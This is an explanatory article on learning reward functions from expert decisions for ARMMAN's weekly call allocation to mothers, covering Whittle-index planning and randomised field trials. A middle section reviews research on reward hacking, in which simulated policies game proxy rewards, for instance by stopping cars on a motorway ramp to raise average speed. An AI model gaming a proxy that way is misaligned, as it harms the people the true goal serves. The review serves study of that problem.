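# Learning reward functions from expert decisions in sequential allocation

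## Sequential allocation, reward functions and learning from experts

Sequential allocation means deciding repeatedly who receives a limited resource, where today's choice affects tomorrow's needs. A tuberculosis programme that can follow up only some of its patients each week faces this problem, as does a wildlife park with too few ranger patrols. Organisations increasingly use an algorithm for these decisions. The algorithm needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each state a recipient can be in, and it maximises the total over all recipients and all weeks. Usually someone writes this function down in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from an expert's decisions and looks for the reward function that those decisions maximise, at least roughly.

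### ARMMAN's calls

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit for maternal and child health, runs mMitra, a programme that sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages. The messages last a minute or two and match the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the infant. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on five years of joint work between ARMMAN and AI researchers, reports that about 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within the first three months. To keep mothers listening, health workers telephone some of them. A live call can solve a practical problem or give personal encouragement.

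There are far too few callers to phone every mother each week. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that began in April 2021 and had an average of 225 calls a week for a group of 7,668 mothers. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses records from the same year, when ARMMAN made 71 calls a week among 2,127 mothers, a group that excluded those who listened well without help. A later trial had 300 calls a week for 3,000 mothers.

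ARMMAN's research partners first used a one-shot model to predict which mothers were likely to drop out, so that they could be called, but later gave it up. There can be many more mothers at high risk of dropping out than available calls, and a single prediction gives no way to reorder the list from week to week. A call also won't necessarily keep a high-risk mother listening.

### The restless bandit

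The restless bandit model replaced the prediction. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, one chooses which of several arms to pull. Here the arms are mothers, and pulling an arm means telephoning her. In the classic version, an arm that nobody pulls stays in the same state. Peter Whittle dropped that assumption in the late 1980s, as Niño-Mora (2023) recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*. The arms are called "restless" here because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them.

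In ARMMAN's version, each of N mothers is in one of two states each week. She is listening (state 1) if she stayed on at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week, and not listening (state 0) otherwise. The planner has two actions for each mother, calling and not calling, and can make at most K calls a week. A mother in state s has probability p₁(s) of listening next week if she is called and p₀(s) if she is not, which gives four probabilities per mother. The difference p₁(s) − p₀(s) is the uplift of a call.

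The planner has to estimate these probabilities. A mother stays in the programme for a limited time and receives few calls, if any, so her own record has too little data to show how a call affects her. Mate and colleagues therefore took the records of 4,238 earlier mothers, grouped them into 40 clusters by listening pattern, and assigned each new mother to a cluster using enrolment data such as her age, education, income and who in the family owns the phone. Later versions of the system predict the probabilities with a neural network. In both cases, a mother's "uplift" is an estimate based on other mothers with similar enrolment data.

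What remains is the reward function, and it is very short: R(s) = s. The planner scores one point for each mother who is listening and nothing for each mother who is not. A policy is a rule that says whom to call, given everyone's current state, and the planner wants the policy with the highest expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ R(sᵢₜ),

where sᵢₜ is the state of mother i in week t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes next month's listening count for somewhat less than this week's.

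ARMMAN aims to improve the health of mothers and infants, but its phone logs record listening. The reward R(s) = s is therefore a proxy, used in place of the goal because it can be measured. It is also the same for every mother. Jain and colleagues learned from interviews with ARMMAN's staff that the system was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications, although low-risk mothers have more resources and social networks to fall back on. The system was working correctly, but its reward function has no term for risk, so a policy that maximises it does not favour a high-risk mother over a low-risk one who responds equally well to a call.

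### The Whittle index

With two states per mother, 7,668 mothers have 2 to the power of 7,668 joint states, a number with about 2,300 digits. The textbook method, dynamic programming, computes a value for each joint state. In the classic problem, where arms change state only when pulled, John Gittins and a co-author showed that it is optimal to score each arm separately and always pull the one with the highest score. This result does not carry over to restless arms, which can change state even when they are not pulled. Niño-Mora reviews Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result that the restless problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Specialists regard this as stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness, and it holds even when nothing about the arms' behaviour is random.

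Whittle's way round was to loosen the budget. Suppose that the planner must keep to K calls a week only on average. One can then drop the budget altogether and pay the planner a subsidy λ for each mother left uncalled, set high enough that the average comes out right. Since the mothers no longer compete for calls, the large problem falls apart into N small ones, each about a single mother, and these are easy. For one mother in state s the two actions are worth

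Q(s, no call) = λ + R(s) + γ[p₀(s)V(1) + (1 − p₀(s))V(0)]

Q(s, call) = R(s) + γ[p₁(s)V(1) + (1 − p₁(s))V(0)]

where V(1) and V(0) are the values of finding her listening or not listening next week, if the planner takes the better action from then on. The Whittle index of the mother in state s is the smallest λ at which these two lines are equal. In words, it is the smallest payment for not calling her that would make the planner indifferent. A mother whom a call would help a great deal has a high index, because only a large payment would compensate for leaving her alone.

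Each week the planner looks up every mother's index for her current state and calls the K mothers with the highest values. This takes little enough computation for a charity to run. Mate and colleagues had 40 clusters and two states, so they could calculate all 80 index values once, in advance. ARMMAN has used a system of this kind, called SAHELI, since April 2022, and Verma and colleagues report that it has served more than 350,000 mothers.

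The rule is a heuristic. It assumes indexability, meaning that as the subsidy rises, the set of states in which the planner prefers not to call only grows, from none of them to all of them. Once the strict weekly budget is restored, ranking by index is generally not optimal. Whittle conjectured that the loss per arm disappears as the number of arms and the number of pulls grow in fixed proportion. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved that in this limit the best policy with a strict budget does as well per arm as a policy with the loosened one. Mate and colleagues cite that paper for the optimality of the index rule itself, though for the long-run average of rewards, whereas they maximise the discounted total. With thousands of mothers and a few dozen types, ARMMAN is at least the kind of case the approximation was meant for.

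### Two mothers and one call

An example with invented numbers shows how the reward function affects who is called. Suppose there is one call to make and two mothers, A and B, neither of whom is listening. A is at low risk of complications and B is at high risk. A call would raise A's chance of listening next week from 0.40 to 0.70, an uplift of 0.30, and B's from 0.10 to 0.30, an uplift of 0.20.

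Look one week ahead and leave out discounting, so that γ is 1 and the value of next week's state is just its reward. Setting the two Q lines equal, this week's reward cancels, and what is left is

λ = [p₁(0) − p₀(0)] × [R(1) − R(0)].

The first bracket is the uplift, and the second is the reward gap, which is the mother's reward in the good state minus her reward in the bad one. The index is their product. ARMMAN's fixed reward gives every mother a gap of 1, so A's index is 0.30, B's is 0.20, and A gets the call. B is more likely than A to keep missing messages without a call (90% against 60%), but this doesn't affect the choice because the baseline chances drop out of the formula, leaving only the change that a call brings about.

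The table gives the outcome under some other reward functions. Each pair of rewards is for not listening and listening, in that order.

| Rewards for A | Rewards for B | Index of A | Index of B | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 0 and 1 | 5 and 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | A |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
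| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.20 | B |

Adding 5 to both of B's rewards does not make the planner more likely to choose her for a call, because it receives the extra 5 whether or not she listens, and so whether or not anyone calls. This is true over any number of weeks, since adding a constant to a mother's reward in every state raises the total by the same amount under every policy.

Multiplying everybody's rewards by ten changes nothing either. Both observations follow from a general fact that Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that adding a constant to a reward function and multiplying it by a positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the factor has to be the same for all the mothers. If only B's gap grows, her priority rises. She ties with A at a gap of 1.5 and gets the call at 2. Shrinking A's gap can have the same result, and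 at a gap of zero, no uplift, however large, would earn A a call. Jain and colleagues tried a zero gap for low-risk mothers in a simulation, with both rewards set to 0.3.

Planning only one week ahead can lead to poor decisions. Mate and colleagues simulated a mix of "self-correcting" mothers, who sometimes miss messages but resume listening without help, and "non-recoverable" mothers, who may never resume once they stop. A planner who maximised next week's listening did worse than one who chose at random. In their trial, 48% of mothers were non-recoverable, defined as having a chance below 0.2 of resuming without a call. B, whose chance is 0.10, meets this definition, and A does not.

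Suppose that B, once she is listening, keeps it up from one week to the next with probability 0.90, and A with probability 0.70, in both cases without calls. As long as a call does no more for a mother who is already listening than for one who is not (which has to be so with these numbers), the full index of a mother in state 0 works out at

γ × uplift × reward gap ÷ (1 − γ[p₀(1) − p₀(0)]).

With γ at 0.9 and both gaps at 1, this gives 0.37 for A and 0.64 for B. B now gets the call because a successful call would lead to more weeks of listening for her than for A, not because of her risk of complications. The reward gap is still a plain multiplier, so the one-week version is good enough for reasoning about gaps.

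In this model, if high-risk mothers matter more, their gaps should be larger, but it is hard to say how much larger. In the one-week example, a gap of 1.2 for B would leave the decision unchanged, while a gap of 1.6 would reverse it. A health worker may be sure that B should get the call but have no opinion on whether B's listening is worth 1.6 times or three times as much as A's.

### The inverse problem

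Hence the appeal of running the calculation backwards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi spell it out. Take a decision problem in which everything is specified except the reward: the states, the actions, and the probabilities of moving between states. Add a set of expert trajectories, each of them a sequence of states with the action that the expert took in each. Then find the reward function that best explains the trajectories. (Much hangs on "best explains", and several very different reward functions may explain the same decisions equally well.)

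For ARMMAN, a trajectory is a large table with a row for every mother and a column for every week, showing whether she listened and whether she got a call. The natural expert is the manager who oversees the service calls. The unknowns are each mother's rewards in the two states. By the argument about constants, only the gap between these two rewards can affect whom the planner calls, and only its size relative to the other mothers' gaps matters. Jain and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to apply IRL to restless bandits, let each mother have her own rewards.

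In a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963), *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy, and found answers for some simple cases. The usual starting point, however, is Rudolf Kalman's 1964 paper, to which Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, trace the field of inverse optimal control. Engineers normally choose a cost, for instance on a system's drift from its target and on the effort of correcting it, and derive the control rule that minimises it. Kalman started with a linear rule and worked out when it is optimal for some quadratic cost. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. He hoped, among other things, for computational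 models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to specify by hand. In an early success that drew wide attention, researchers inferred from an expert's helicopter flying how the expert weighed 24 features, and used the result to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

### Copying the decisions instead

A more direct way to use an expert's decisions is to copy them. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a function that predicts the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward function or transition probabilities, and it does not assume that the expert is pursuing a particular goal. Where examples are plentiful and conditions will change little from year to year, cloning a competent manager may well be enough for a programme.

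Fitting a policy directly to an expert's decisions is less safe when there are few examples. Palan and colleagues simulated a small control system with four state variables and two inputs, which a noisy expert tried to keep steady. They then fitted policies to varying numbers of the expert's actions. Policies fitted directly to the demonstrations sometimes had infinite cost, but this never happened when the fitted policy was also required to be optimal for some quadratic cost. The assumption that the expert was optimising something compensated for part of the missing data. The researchers wanted a good policy rather than the expert's true cost function, and they point out that even an exactly known policy is consistent with more than one cost function. A linear control system is also very different from a call centre. But data are scarce in allocation too, since ten weeks of a manager's decisions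 cover only a minute fraction of the possible joint states.

The main argument for inferring the reward, which Arora and Doshi credit to Russell, is that a reward function still applies when the environment changes, and at most needs extending to new states. A learned policy can become unusable after even a slight change, such as a shift in the transition probabilities. In the example of the two mothers, the gaps are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B gets the call. If B's husband then starts taking the family's only phone to work, the uplift of calling her falls to 0.10 and her index to 0.20, below A's 0.30. A planner who has the reward function recomputes and calls A, while one who has only the copied rule, "if neither is listening, call B", keeps calling B. The same recomputation also handles a bigger budget, because a second call goes to the next mother on the list.

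This contrast is a little unfair to cloning, because a clone need not be so crude. One could fit a priority score to the expert's choices and call the K mothers with the highest scores, and the same score could be used if the budget changed. The score could also take estimated uplift as an input, which would make the clone more like an index. The advantage of a reward function is that it separates how much a call would achieve from how much that achievement is worth, while a score combines them. If the effect of calls changes, the planner can update that estimate without changing the reward function. This helps only if the expert's priorities stay the same.

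New recipients need something further. If the inferred reward is a pair of numbers attached to mother B by name, it is useless for mother C, who enrolled yesterday. The common remedy, which Arora and Doshi set out in general form, is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where one feature might be 1 whenever a mother is listening, and another 1 only when she is listening and at high risk. The expert's decisions then serve to estimate the weights. With weights of 1 and 1 on those two features, every low-risk mother has a gap of 1 and every high-risk mother a gap of 2, including mothers whom the expert has never come across.

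## Theory and simulations of how a fixed reward departs from the goal

A reward function written in advance can depart from the goal in four ways. It can leave out something that matters, such as a mother's risk of complications. It can measure a proxy for the goal, as ARMMAN does by counting listening instead of health. It can combine outcomes across recipients in a way that nobody would endorse after seeing the result. And it can stay the same while the organisation's priorities change.

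### Four departures with two mothers

In the earlier example the call has an uplift of 0.30 for A, who is at low risk, and 0.20 for B, who is at high risk, so with equal gaps A gets it. (The numbers added below are invented too.)

Suppose that ARMMAN, if asked, would value a high-risk mother's listening at twice a low-risk mother's. A call to A is then worth 0.30 and a call to B 0.40. The planner's reward omits risk, so it picks A, which is worth 0.10 less than calling B. Choosing between them at random would do better, averaging 0.35. But calling A is still worth 0.30 more than making no call.

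Even when the weights are right, a stand-in can mislead in ways the phone log doesn't show. A message that plays while the phone lies on a shelf still passes ARMMAN's 30-second test for listening. If half of A's uplift of 0.30 came from such weeks, her real uplift would be 0.15, below B's 0.20. Listening can also improve health more for some mothers than for others. Suppose a week of listening raises the chance of attending the next check-up by 5 percentage points for A, whose sisters have already told her most of the advice, and by 20 points for B. A call then adds 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 to A's expected attendance and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 to B's.

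Summing rewards over mothers is also a choice. Suppose the planner can make one call a week for ten weeks and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that both mothers have stopped listening again by the start of each week.

| Who gets the ten calls | Expected weeks of listening, A | Expected weeks of listening, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 7.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Five each | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| All to B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

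A manager may well prefer five calls each, but no choice of gaps can represent that preference. A call to A adds 0.30 times her gap and a call to B adds 0.20 times hers, and whichever product is larger in week one is larger in all ten weeks. If B's gap is exactly 1.5 times A's, the three schedules tie. Otherwise, the highest-scoring schedule gives all ten calls to one mother.

Priorities can also change. Suppose ARMMAN has written a gap of 2 for B, so B gets the call. In June a new clinic starts following up with the high-risk mothers in B's district, and the charity now considers the two mothers' listening equally important. Under the old reward B keeps getting the call, although A should now get it. Better estimates of uplift would not help, because the effect of a call has not changed.

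### Why index rules leave some recipients with nothing

When people are ranked by index, a small difference in score can decide whether someone is treated at all. In ARMMAN's model, a mother has only two index values, one for each state, and she gets no call in a week when both are below the cut-off. The formula doesn't include how long she has waited, so if both values stay below the cut-off, she never gets a call.

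*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) simulated 100 arms with 10 activations per step over 1,000 steps. An equal split would have given each arm 100 activations. Under a Whittle index rule, almost half of the arms received none, and about 30% received more than 50 each.

In their model, the planner sees an arm's state only when it activates the arm. The rest of the time it relies on a belief, the probability that the arm is in the good state. If the planner leaves an arm inactive, this belief drifts towards a fixed value, and so the arm's index settles too. Once the index has settled below the cut-off, the planner will activate the arm again only if the other arms change. ARMMAN's planner has more information because the phone system records everyone's listening every week. But Li and Varakantham describe a second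 mechanism that does not depend on hidden states. Recipients who get no help fall into bad states where help achieves little, which lowers their priority further.

None of this is a malfunction, because concentrating help is how the rule maximises the sum. It may not even be a departure from the goal, since leaving out people for whom a call does nothing is good management. It becomes a departure when the people left out would benefit somewhat less than others but need the help more, or when the organisation thinks that everyone is owed a minimum. Li and Varakantham impose such a minimum as a constraint. In the same simulation they required two activations per arm in every 50 steps, which commits 200 of the 500 activations available in that time, or 40% of the budget. (Other researchers change the objective itself to favour equity.)

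### Omitted attributes under a resource limit

Omitting an attribute from the reward does most harm when the optimiser can take resources away from that attribute. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources rule out having a lot of all of them. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

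If this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The lowest value may still be tolerable.

A further theorem gives conditions under which optimizing the proxy pushes the person's utility below any level u, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The states that are both feasible and worth at least u to the person must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. One state in the set then has the highest proxy score. From there the robot can still raise the proxy by taking more from a missing attribute, but the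 resulting state is outside the set. Since that state is feasible, its utility must be below u. In an example about recommending online content, the proxy includes two of four attributes. Whichever two the designer picks, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

A weekly call list does not satisfy the proviso. The planner controls only the calls, and a mother who gets no call keeps the chance of listening she already had (0.10 for B). ARMMAN can therefore lose at most the difference between the best use of its calls and the planner's use of them. A weaker form of the result about minimum values still holds. A group whose listening earned no reward would get no calls as long as anyone else could gain from one. The limit on the loss also depends on calls having a separate budget. If ARMMAN moved staff from other work to the telephones because the listening figures were good, that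 other work would be an omitted attribute that could decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who revises the proxy at regular intervals to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. If the robot may waste resources, the safest course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee of improvement supports reviewing a call programme's reward regularly, though it assumes the reviewer knows which attributes currently matter most.

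### When a higher proxy can mean a lower true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when one can be sure that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected totals under the two rewards. In words, moving from π to π′ looks like progress on one measure and is a step back on the other.

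If policies may randomise freely, every pair of reward functions is hackable except pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function gives every policy the same value. This follows because a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, with each frequency multiplied by the corresponding reward and the results summed. If these frequencies are the coordinates of a policy, policies of equal value lie on parallel planes. Outside these exceptions, the two reward functions increase in different directions, so from any interior point some step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other.

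This condition is so strict that it catches harmless cases. Suppose the true gap for B is 1.2 and the fixed reward sets it at 1. Both rewards rank calling A first (0.30), calling B second (0.24 under the true reward, 0.20 under the fixed one) and calling nobody last. If a planner that randomises moves 10 percentage points of probability away from calling B, 7 to calling A and 3 to calling nobody, the fixed reward rises by 0.001 and the true reward falls by 0.003. The pair is therefore hackable, even though a planner that maximises either reward always calls A. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice.

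An index rule is deterministic except when breaking ties, and a finite problem has a finite set of deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in how often they visit the various states and actions, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof doesn't show that R(s) = s is such a proxy. It isn't one when B's true gap is 2, because A and B then change places. They show how sensitive unhackability is to the true reward with the example of a robot that cleans three rooms and earns the same reward for each. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the equal rewards are unhackable. If the last room is worth 3, they are hackable, because the robot would rank cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the last one, which is worth more than the two together.

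The theorem applies to both inferred and written rewards. Skalse and colleagues expect almost all learned rewards to be hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. For a programme like ARMMAN's, this means someone should look at the call list an inferred reward produces before the programme uses that list.

### How much a designer would have to specify

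Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a much more capable optimiser. In their model, a designer writes an objective that scores outcomes without knowing which outcomes are attainable, and an agent that knows the environment then maximises it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between two benchmarks. One is the value of a policy chosen with no information, such as the output of an untrained network. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. The other is the value of competently maximising an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be far worse because a very capable agent might rearrange the world to suit a meaningless score.

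Their main theorem is a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward the written objective must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best objective that contains no information. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between two coins that land heads with those probabilities. D is large when safe outcomes are rare. The factor 1/p arises because the designer needs a ranked list of safe outcomes when any single one will probably be unattainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

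Whether the bound is a practical obstacle depends on the parameter values. With a threshold of 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. But Marklund and colleagues are considering outcomes so complex that specifying just one might take terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about another. (A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards, with independence between the groups.) A call programme is close to the opposite case, because the value of any outcome is a sum of contributions from individual mothers, each determined by a few numbers. The two benchmarks are also close together here. A planner that maximised arbitrary reward gaps would produce an arbitrary call list,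 which would be roughly as good as a random one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from ARMMAN's planner.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. However little information the objective contains, some proxy exists that beats the uninformed policy if the agent stays close enough to that policy. (The condition is mild: some of the best uninformed policies must sometimes turn out better than others.)

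### Simulations in which the true reward is known

It is hard to tell whether proxies fail in practice when nobody can measure the goal. In a simulator, the experimenter can define both the true reward and the proxy, train a policy on the proxy and score it on the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine proxies in four simulators: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, and varied the learner's power, mainly by changing the size of its neural network. The networks were small by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

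In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the learner became more capable. In four of those, it fell suddenly at some network size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a ramp, and the policy controlled some of the cars. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

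The epidemic simulator used a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and the policy could raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions each day. The proxy reward included health and economic costs but not political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low but incurred a political cost.

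Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies by type of error, and two of the types apply to ARMMAN. When the proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, the true reward fell in one of four cases, and in a second after longer training. When the proxy measured different things to capture the same idea, the true reward fell in three of four cases. The remaining proxy, which measured speed on only part of the road, also failed. In ARMMAN, giving high-risk mothers too small a gap is a weighting error, while counting listening in place of health is an error in what is measured. These results suggest that substituting listening for health is a bigger concern than the weights, but they come from only nine hand-picked cases.

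A proxy can fail in this way even when it tracks the goal closely. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between proxy and true reward in most of their cases, including some where the true reward fell. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, produces. For example, high speed goes with short commutes when people drive normally, which hardly ever includes parking on a ramp indefinitely. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

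They tested the definition in three of the same simulators, among others. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
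| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every environment, and in traffic the loss was about 25 times as large. The penalty in the fourth column grows as the policy visits situations that are rare under the base policy. With this penalty, training on the proxy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control but only about 11% in the pandemic. These results use the best penalty strength, which the experimenters could identify because they knew the true reward. A charity does not know the true reward, but the method also did well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

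The penalty comes from a theorem. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and both gains over the base policy are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. With r at 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² at 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. With χ² at 9 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The correlation says little about situations that the base policy rarely produces, so the further a policy strays, the less a rise in the proxy proves.

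A glucose simulator can show that health and cost objectives conflict, but researchers have to decide which is the goal, and the two groups chose opposite ones. Laidlaw and colleagues used the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin. Pan and colleagues used a measure of health risk as the proxy. Their true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Their larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall.

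These policies could reach states that nobody had planned for, such as a motorway with a permanently blocked ramp. ARMMAN's planner, by contrast, only chooses names for a list, and each mother is still in one of the same two states, listening or not listening. The index rule is also close to optimal for its reward when there are many mothers, so a more powerful optimiser is unlikely to change behaviour suddenly. A steady loss like the one in the two-mothers example is more likely, and it would be present from the first week and hard to notice.

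### Would a better-written reward be enough?

If the reward omits risk, ARMMAN could add it by giving every high-risk mother a gap of 2. Much of the evidence supports this kind of fix. Wrong proportions in the reward did little damage in most of the simulations by Pan and colleagues, and Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can usually patch a reward once someone has identified the failure. They worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, but this is less of a problem for a call list than for a superintelligent agent.

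Patching can also be partly automatic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a person's written proxy and trains a policy on it. A judge then compares pairs of trajectories, one from that policy and one from a trusted reference policy, and picks the better one in each pair. The method uses these choices to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward wherever the proxy set it too high, and the cycle repeats. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, this matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons. The judge in these experiments was a formula that applied the true reward with some random error, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a health worker's answers.

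Somebody has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. A blocked ramp is easy to see, but a high-risk mother who stops listening is recorded as one more zero in a log of thousands, and it took interviews with ARMMAN's staff to reveal the neglect of risk. Somebody must also quantify the gap between the reward and the goal, which even a manager who is sure of the right decision may be unable to do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the usual cycle of training, watching and editing by hand is slow and requires expertise that many domain specialists lack.

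Inferring the reward from a manager's decisions means that nobody has to set its values by hand. It may even correct for a reward that is only a stand-in for the goal. If the manager favours mothers for whom listening leads to check-ups, the inferred gaps will reflect this even though the log doesn't record check-ups. But an inferred reward goes out of date just as a written one does, unless someone fits it again. If it also has the same form, a pair of numbers per mother added up over all mothers, it can't represent a preference for sharing calls among them. Suppose that the manager in the ten-week example alternates her calls between A and B. The gaps that best fit her choices make a call to either mother worth the same, so a planner using those gaps could give all ten calls to A and get an equally good score.

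## What field trials and audits show about fixed rewards

ARMMAN and its research partners have run four randomised trials of call lists that maximise the fixed reward R(s) = s. Together, the trials give good evidence that such lists keep more mothers listening. Two of them also examined effects on health, for which the evidence is much weaker.

### Listening in the first two trials

In the 2021 trial, Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 women at random into three groups. ARMMAN made no calls to the first group, although any woman could still request one. In the second, health workers called women in order of enrolment, a simple rotation that charities often use. In the third, they called the women with the highest Whittle indices. The second and third groups received the same number of calls, which reached about 20% of each group over seven weeks. The callers did not know which group a woman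 was in.

Listening usually declines over time, so the researchers measured how much of the decline the calls prevented. For each woman, they subtracted her state in each week (1 for listening, 0 for not) from her state at the start and added up the differences. A woman who began as a listener and then missed three weeks has three "engagement drops", and one who began as a non-listener and then listened for two weeks has minus two.

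The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The index group had 622 fewer, a 32.0% reduction (p = 0.044), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance 4.4% of the time if the calls had no effect. The rotation group had only 101 fewer drops than the group without calls (p = 0.740). The index group had 28.3% fewer drops than the rotation group, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098).

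The percentages refer to the decline in listening, which was small. Over the seven weeks, the share of women listening averaged about 3.6 percentage points below its starting level without calls and about 2.5 points below it with the index list.

In the first week, every call on the index list went to a woman who was not listening, and these women came from only four of the 40 clusters. Under rotation, 64% of the calls went to non-listeners, and the women called came from 20 clusters. Of the non-listeners called in week one, 31.2% of those on the index list were listening again by week seven, compared with 13.7% under rotation. Some of this gap may exist because the index list picked women who were more likely to resume anyway.

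Verma and colleagues describe a second trial, with three groups of 3,000 women. One group received no calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, using indices from a different model for each group. The two-stage model is trained to predict each woman's listening as accurately as possible, and the planner then computes the indices from its predictions. Decision-focused learning trains the same neural network on how good the resulting call list is, so training mainly corrects the errors that would change who gets a call.

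| Trial | How women were chosen | Calls | Drops prevented | Reduction against no calls | Drops prevented per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rotation | about 1,575 | 101 | 5% | 0.06 |
| First | Whittle index, clustered data | about 1,575 | 622 | 32% | 0.39 |
| Second | Whittle index, two-stage model | 1,800 | 181 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Second | Whittle index, decision-focused model | 1,800 | 560 | 31% | 0.31 |

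The 32% and the 31% are not directly comparable. In the second trial, 60% of the women in each treated group received calls, rather than 20%, so the list had to include women who had less to gain.

### Training for the decision

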